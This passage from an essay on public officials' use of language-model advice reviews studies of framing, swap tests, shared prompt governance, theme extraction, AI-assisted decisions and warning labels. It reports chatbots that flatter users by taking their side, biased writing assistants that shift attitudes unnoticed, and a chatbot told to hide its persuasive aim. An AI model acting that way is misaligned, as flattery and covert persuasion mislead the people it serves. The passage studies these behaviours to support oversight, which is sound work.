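She then has to decide whether the recommendation should have changed. A minister's stated goal can be a good reason to change it, but a party label isn't evidence about traffic. When the source has been swapped, Helming and Marsh suggest also removing the name and asking what evidence would be needed to accept the claim, which shifts attention from who made the claim to whether it is true.

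If a model follows the user's leanings, rewording the prompt may help. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when users made statements instead of asking questions, and that sycophancy increased as users sounded more certain. Turning statements into questions reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. An official should therefore ask "Which would cut traffic more, a road charge or more buses?" instead of saying "I'm sure a road charge is the answer."

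Swap tests detect answers that change when they shouldn't, so they miss any fault that appears in every version of an answer. For example, a model that recommends the charge to everyone and never mentions disabled passengers would pass every swap of party, source and wording.

### Principles, shared prompts and written protocols

In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (July 2026), Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha cover much of the same ground as AlgorithmWatch's guidelines, with less detail on procedure. They call for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Like Helming and Marsh, they want a named person to answer for the work. They also want governments to choose their models deliberately and stay able to work without them, which the seven steps don't cover.

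Under fairness, Fourie and colleagues ask policymakers to identify whom a model has under-represented and look for sources elsewhere. They attribute the problem mainly to the text the model learned from. AlgorithmWatch stresses that officials' own prompts can also create bias, so a team that followed only CRAFT might look for missing groups without considering how typing "congestion tax" affected the answer.

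CRAFT's best idea for a busy department is that disclosure should grow with the model's role, so a department would explain much more when a model suggested the options than when it only corrected grammar. Fourie and colleagues follow this rule in the CRAFT paper, disclosing that a model helped to collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the summary table and helped with the final edit. That is more than most labels disclose, but it leaves out which suggestions they accepted or rejected, which Helming and Marsh's record would include.

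In *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (June 2026), Mushkani argues that a standard prompt used across a city government works like a policy and needs similar oversight. A shared repository would list each prompt's author group, the neighbourhood it concerns, the value it is meant to promote and a log of changes. The city could let anyone contribute, have maintainers review every prompt, or combine maintainer review with a right for representative organisations to block a prompt pending a review. For questions that need deliberation, the pilot's checklist requires at least one prompt written from the opposing position.

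In the pilot, community groups and urban practitioners in a large North American city wrote 443 prompts, which Mushkani expanded to 3,317, partly by paraphrasing them. A single model then resolved 50 short dilemmas about streets and public space. It chose a compromise 24 per cent of the time with a prompt written by one author, and 48 to 52 per cent of the time with prompts from the shared collections. Twelve raters from six groups scored how acceptable the answers were to their own group. The average score rose from 4.35 out of 7 with the single author's prompt to 5.48 when organisations could block prompts.

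This is good evidence that the choice of prompt changes the advice, but weaker evidence that the rules improve it. The collection that anyone could add to produced about as many compromises as the reviewed ones, and there were only twelve raters. A compromise may also please everyone without helping a city decide where to put a bus lane. Mushkani accepts that compromises can favour the status quo and are often wrong in an emergency, and that well-funded groups could take control of the repository while claiming to speak for the community.

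Choosing how an AI reads documents is a framing decision too. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge looked for themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways. Five experts read the documents closely and caught assumptions that the AI models missed. A statistical model grouped words that appear together into 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them. Analysts working with a customised version of GPT-4 built 12 themes from 713 labelled passages. An automated script produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers merged into nine.

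All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security. But the researchers had to write the rules for merging the script's 57 themes, and whoever writes such rules decides which themes remain separate. A minister told that a consultation raised nine concerns would need to know the merging rule to tell whether "bus fares" had been merged into "cost of living".

Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods. Technical facts can still rule some out. A department that needs quotations can't rely on the statistical model, and one that isn't allowed to send documents to an outside company can't use a commercial chatbot. The choice among the remaining methods depends on how much speed, depth and control the department wants. Turobov and Coyle recommend the assisted method as the default, with a written protocol for each product and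 approval from an accountable officer. Even with a better model, someone would still need to be accountable for the themes.

### Whether AI advice exposes a misleading framing

All these proposals assume that people make better decisions once somebody points out how a question is framed. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began inside the British government, tested something close to this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). In the study, 3,793 British and American adults faced everyday choices containing a detail that often misleads people. One group had no AI, while another had to consult a chatbot based on Gemini before answering. The table shows how much the detail changed their answers.

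| The misleading detail | What moved | Without AI | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A £300 fee already paid for a hotel room, instead of £30 | Share who kept the hotel when a better, free room became available | 29 points | 16 points |
| One late arrival on the more reliable route to the airport | Share who switched to the less reliable route | 32 points | 10 points |
| A random number, either 100 or 50,000 | Median guess at daily births in the US | 24,000 | 2,000 |
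| A plainly inferior magazine subscription on the list | Share who chose the cheap subscription | 10 points | 30 points |

AI advice helped with the first three but made the last one worse. The chatbot often recognised that the inferior subscription was there to make the expensive one look good, but still recommended the expensive one as the most logical choice from a direct comparison. An AI adviser could also describe its framing well and still let that framing determine its recommendation.

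Another version of the chatbot asked questions to make people reflect instead of giving answers. It didn't significantly reduce the effect of the fee, the late arrival or the random number, but it made people's answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent. When everyone faced new choices involving sunk costs and inferior options without AI, the groups did about equally well, so the benefits of AI advice didn't carry over.

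These results need caution because many people gave up. Ninety-four per cent of those without AI finished, compared with 70 per cent of those who had to consult it and 65 per cent of those with the reflective version. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink a lot or even reverse. The choices were also simple, and most had a better answer that the chatbot could point to, unlike the question of whether a pound should count double for a poorer resident.

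### Whether warnings work

General warnings about an AI's behaviour have not worked well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a banner that also warned of harm to relationships. Both banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective. Neither reliably made them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. A department shouldn't expect much from a banner, although the results don't rule out a small benefit and a quarrel with a friend is more personal than a transport plan.

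Warnings also failed to stop biased AI suggestions from changing people's views on public issues. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about such issues with an assistant that suggested biased text, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most didn't notice the bias or its effect on them. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift.

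Specific disclosure did better in a study of political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent label saying that the content came from AI, similar to what the EU's AI Act has required of chatbots since 2 August 2026. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

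| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label added almost no information, since 98 to 99 per cent of every group knew they were talking to an AI. From the instructions, people learned which way the chatbot would push and how. This is encouraging for framing statements, which also give a direction instead of a general caution. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the goal, the method and the secrecy together, so it is unclear which of the three mattered. Learning that a chatbot is meant to hide its purpose would put most people on guard.

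An AI adviser may have default weights that nobody planned, in which case there is no secret instruction to reveal. A framing statement should help an official use good evidence and notice the value judgement that comes with it. Lower persuasion is therefore not quite the right aim, since people who moved less may have dismissed good arguments along with bad ones. None of these experiments gave officials a break-even weight, the point at which the recommendation would change, so the case for one rests on its usefulness as arithmetic and on the better record of specific disclosure. A department could test it cheaply by giving half its staff a brief with the weight and half a brief without it, then asking everyone what would change the recommendation.

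### Time, long answers and unread records

Checks take time that officials often don't have. AlgorithmWatch replies that safeguards, and the friction they cause, are part of democracy. That justifies having checks but doesn't establish how many a routine brief needs. Officials can share some of the work. Swapping three details, with ten attempts for each version, takes 60 requests. A department can automate these and run them once for each model it uses, then again after an update. Individual officials would then repeat the test only for unusual or important questions.

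Long statements have a different drawback, because a minister who skips them learns nothing. The briefing needs to state the recommendation, the condition it depends on and who loses. For the road charge, this took three sentences. The prompts, swap tests and rejected options can go in an annex.

The record may go unread. AlgorithmWatch asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork, and Helming and Marsh warn of checkers who approve work but cannot name an alternative framing that the team considered. They would have checkers return any work that lacks a minimal record of the prompts, the checks and what changed as a result. That makes an empty record harder to approve, but a hurried official can still fill in a form without challenging anything. A checker could test whether this has happened by asking the owner what would reverse the recommendation.

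People are more likely to read records if the team uses them for something. In Helming and Marsh's imaginary department, staff review six traffic briefs and notice that shops and disability groups appear in them only when someone asks for them. The team leader adds a list of stakeholders to the guidance, so the next official starts with those groups already listed.
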